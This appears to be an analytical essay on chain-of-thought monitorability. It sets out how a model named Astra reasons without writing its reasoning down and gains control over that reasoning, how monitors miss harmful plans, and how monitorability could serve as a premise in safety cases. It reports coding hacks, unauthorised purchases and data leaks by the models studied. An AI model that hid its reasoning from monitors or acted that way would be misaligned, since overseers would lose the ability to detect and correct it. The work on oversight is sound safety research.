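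On the coding tasks, the monitor wrongly flagged some of Sol's honest solutions because the reasoning mentioned hacks that Sol had tried and then removed. These false positives made Astra's longer reasoning look slightly more monitorable than Sol's.

### What makes models harder to monitor

OpenAI was fairly confident that significant direct grading of the reasoning had not caused the change. Astra's control over its reasoning grew more during reinforcement learning than it had in earlier models, and this control was correlated with Astra's greater ability to work without writing out its reasoning.

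Two months later, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) linked both abilities to ordinary steps in building a model. Models reasoned better without writing when their base model, the version before reinforcement learning, predicted text better, as measured by lower perplexity. Some changes to the architecture also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase models' control over their reasoning.

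OpenAI calls the two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes that together they indicate that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. This view of reinforcement learning is more pessimistic than OpenAI's view in December 2025, but the two findings are compatible. The earlier study measured monitorability directly in two training runs, and a model can gain control over its reasoning without using that control.

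*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that base models with lower perplexity consistently lead to models that can do more without written reasoning. This link is especially awkward because the first stage of training aims to lower perplexity by making models better at predicting text. If the link holds, developers cannot remove the problem as they would correct faulty grading code, because it comes from the same progress that makes their models useful.

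AISI reached a similar conclusion from its own tests of several companies' models. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight of AI might change. AISI then tracked the properties that make models monitorable, and in December *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of them were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

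### The dispute over Astra's architecture

Around the time of Astra's release, news outlets reported that OpenAI had built it as a *looped transformer*. Such a model runs through the same stack of layers several times before it writes the next token, while an ordinary language model does so only once. With 50 layers and four passes, for example, it does 200 layers' worth of calculation without writing anything.

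Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition problems "entirely in its head", which he found extremely concerning. According to Fortune (2026), other safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying and extending the technique until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-author of the 2025 warning, replied that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting", according to TNW. Presumably he feared that competitors would give up readable reasoning if they believed OpenAI had gained an advantage by doing so. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, answered that others might go further even if OpenAI did not, and urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

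OpenAI's system card addresses only part of the concern. In it, OpenAI says it is confident that architecture did not cause the increase in Astra's *control* over its reasoning, but Greenblatt was worried about the ability to reason without writing. OpenAI's November study found that some architectural changes improve that ability. This supports the critics' general point but does not show how much of Astra's improvement came from its architecture, since a better base model would have had the same effect. Training two models that differ only in the looping would help separate the causes.

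Pachocki and his critics agree that monitoring will become harder, as predicted in the November study, on which he was a senior author. They disagree more about how much monitorability has already been lost. The forum essay *Astra is hard to monitor* praises OpenAI's statements on the subject but argues that they seem to play down Astra's loss.

### Fewer alarms from a weaker monitor

OpenAI released Astra despite the decrease because its tests indicated that Astra behaved better than Sol. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that models may be getting safer even as they get harder to monitor. But some of the evidence that Astra is safer comes from monitoring it.

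OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) cites a simulation in which two models, Sol and Astra, both did more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 73 times for Sol and 34 times for Astra. OpenAI judged misbehaviour in this comparison from the chain of thought, which is less informative for Astra. If, hypothetically, the monitor caught 80% of serious cases for Sol but only 40% for Astra, the true numbers would be almost the same, about 91 and 85. Without the real detection rates, we cannot tell from the flags alone how much of the drop came from better behaviour.

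Tests of what a model does are better evidence here. In simulated office work, Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak, in 18.8% of cases, compared with 3.4% for Astra. Astra therefore probably behaves better in situations like these, though it may have recognised some of the cases as tests.

### Monitorability as a premise in a safety case

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's long-term goal is for this documentation to be a full safety case like those in aviation. In November, OpenAI called monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases.

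A simple argument for a model's safety is that a harmful plan would appear in its reasoning and the monitor has found none, so the model probably isn't carrying one out. If the model no longer needs to write its plans down, it is false that a harmful plan would appear there, but the monitor can still find nothing, just as it would if the model were harmless.

The monitor does not have to get any worse for the argument to weaken. Suppose 90% of the harmful plans that worry a developer are too complicated for a model to carry out without writing. The monitor catches 95% of those, and other safeguards catch half of the rest. The share missed is

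0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 9.5%.

If only 40% of the plans require writing in the next model, the share missed is

0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 32%.

Even a perfect monitor would lower this only to 30%, so the developer would have to improve the other safeguards.

Some claims in a safety case can hold even if models need to write out less of their reasoning. OpenAI expects that a monitor could recognise many highly destructive acts from the actions alone. But if a model did poor work on AI safety research, its actions might not reveal whether it did so deliberately or lacked the ability. A safety case that covers deliberately poor work depends much more on the written reasoning.

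### When to withdraw the premise

OpenAI has promised not to accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations. The system card gives no number for the limit. In late November, OpenAI proposed that AI companies adopt shared safety checks, starting with one on monitorability. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that this proposal didn't specify the threshold either.

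One possible trigger is the hardest problem a model can solve without writing out its reasoning. The trigger would need a large safety margin, because this ability can grow quickly between models. AISI's figure rose almost sevenfold, from 6 to 40 minutes. Suppose a safety case assumes that harmful plans take at least 60 minutes to work out. If the trigger were set at 60 minutes, Astra would stay below it at 40, but a similar increase would take the next model to more than four hours. To get a warning one model earlier, the developer would have to set the trigger at about 9 minutes, which Astra already exceeds.

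Base-model perplexity could give an earlier warning, since developers can measure it before they start reinforcement learning. But a change in architecture can also improve unwritten reasoning, so models with the same perplexity may differ in how well they reason without writing. draganover wants every leading developer to publish how perplexity relates to unwritten reasoning in its own models.

A company could count how often a deployed model's reasoning is empty or nearly empty. This takes very little effort, and it would also reveal changes in how customers use the model, such as a shift to settings with less reasoning. When a run has little or no reasoning, the monitor should report "unknown", as Gopinath recommends for missing evidence, and not count the run as safe.

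A rise in control over reasoning is a useful reason to rerun the other tests, but it would be a poor trigger on its own because control can rise without any loss of information.

A developer that sets its own trigger may also be tempted to move it. Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, including OpenAI, must send their evaluations to the EU's AI Office by the time a model reaches the market. TNW reports that they must also include five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. This gives an outside body a chance to notice that a model has passed a limit, though only after the company has finished most of the work.

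### What could replace it

When a model writes too little of its reasoning to monitor well, a developer can sometimes use a smaller model that reasons for longer. OpenAI found in its 2025 study that such a model can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. It calls the extra computation or small loss of capability a *monitorability tax*. OpenAI trained each model in this comparison only once, so the size of the tax is uncertain.

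Asking the model follow-up questions, such as whether it used a hint, also helped the monitor, especially when the model had written little the first time. The model's reasoning before it answered these questions gave the monitor more information than the answers alone. OpenAI describes these results as preliminary. Another option is to use probes, which read a model's activations and don't require it to write anything.

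*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) proposes an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. This stage uses no monitor, so the model does not learn to satisfy one. It improved monitorability in all three test models, whose reasoning had become less monitorable, for example through training to write less.

However, reasoning can predict an answer well without revealing what caused it. In OpenAI's health test, Astra's justifications fitted its answers but did not reveal the influence of the patient's opinion. A developer who used this kind of training would therefore need to repeat the intervention tests afterwards, preferably with hints not used in the training.
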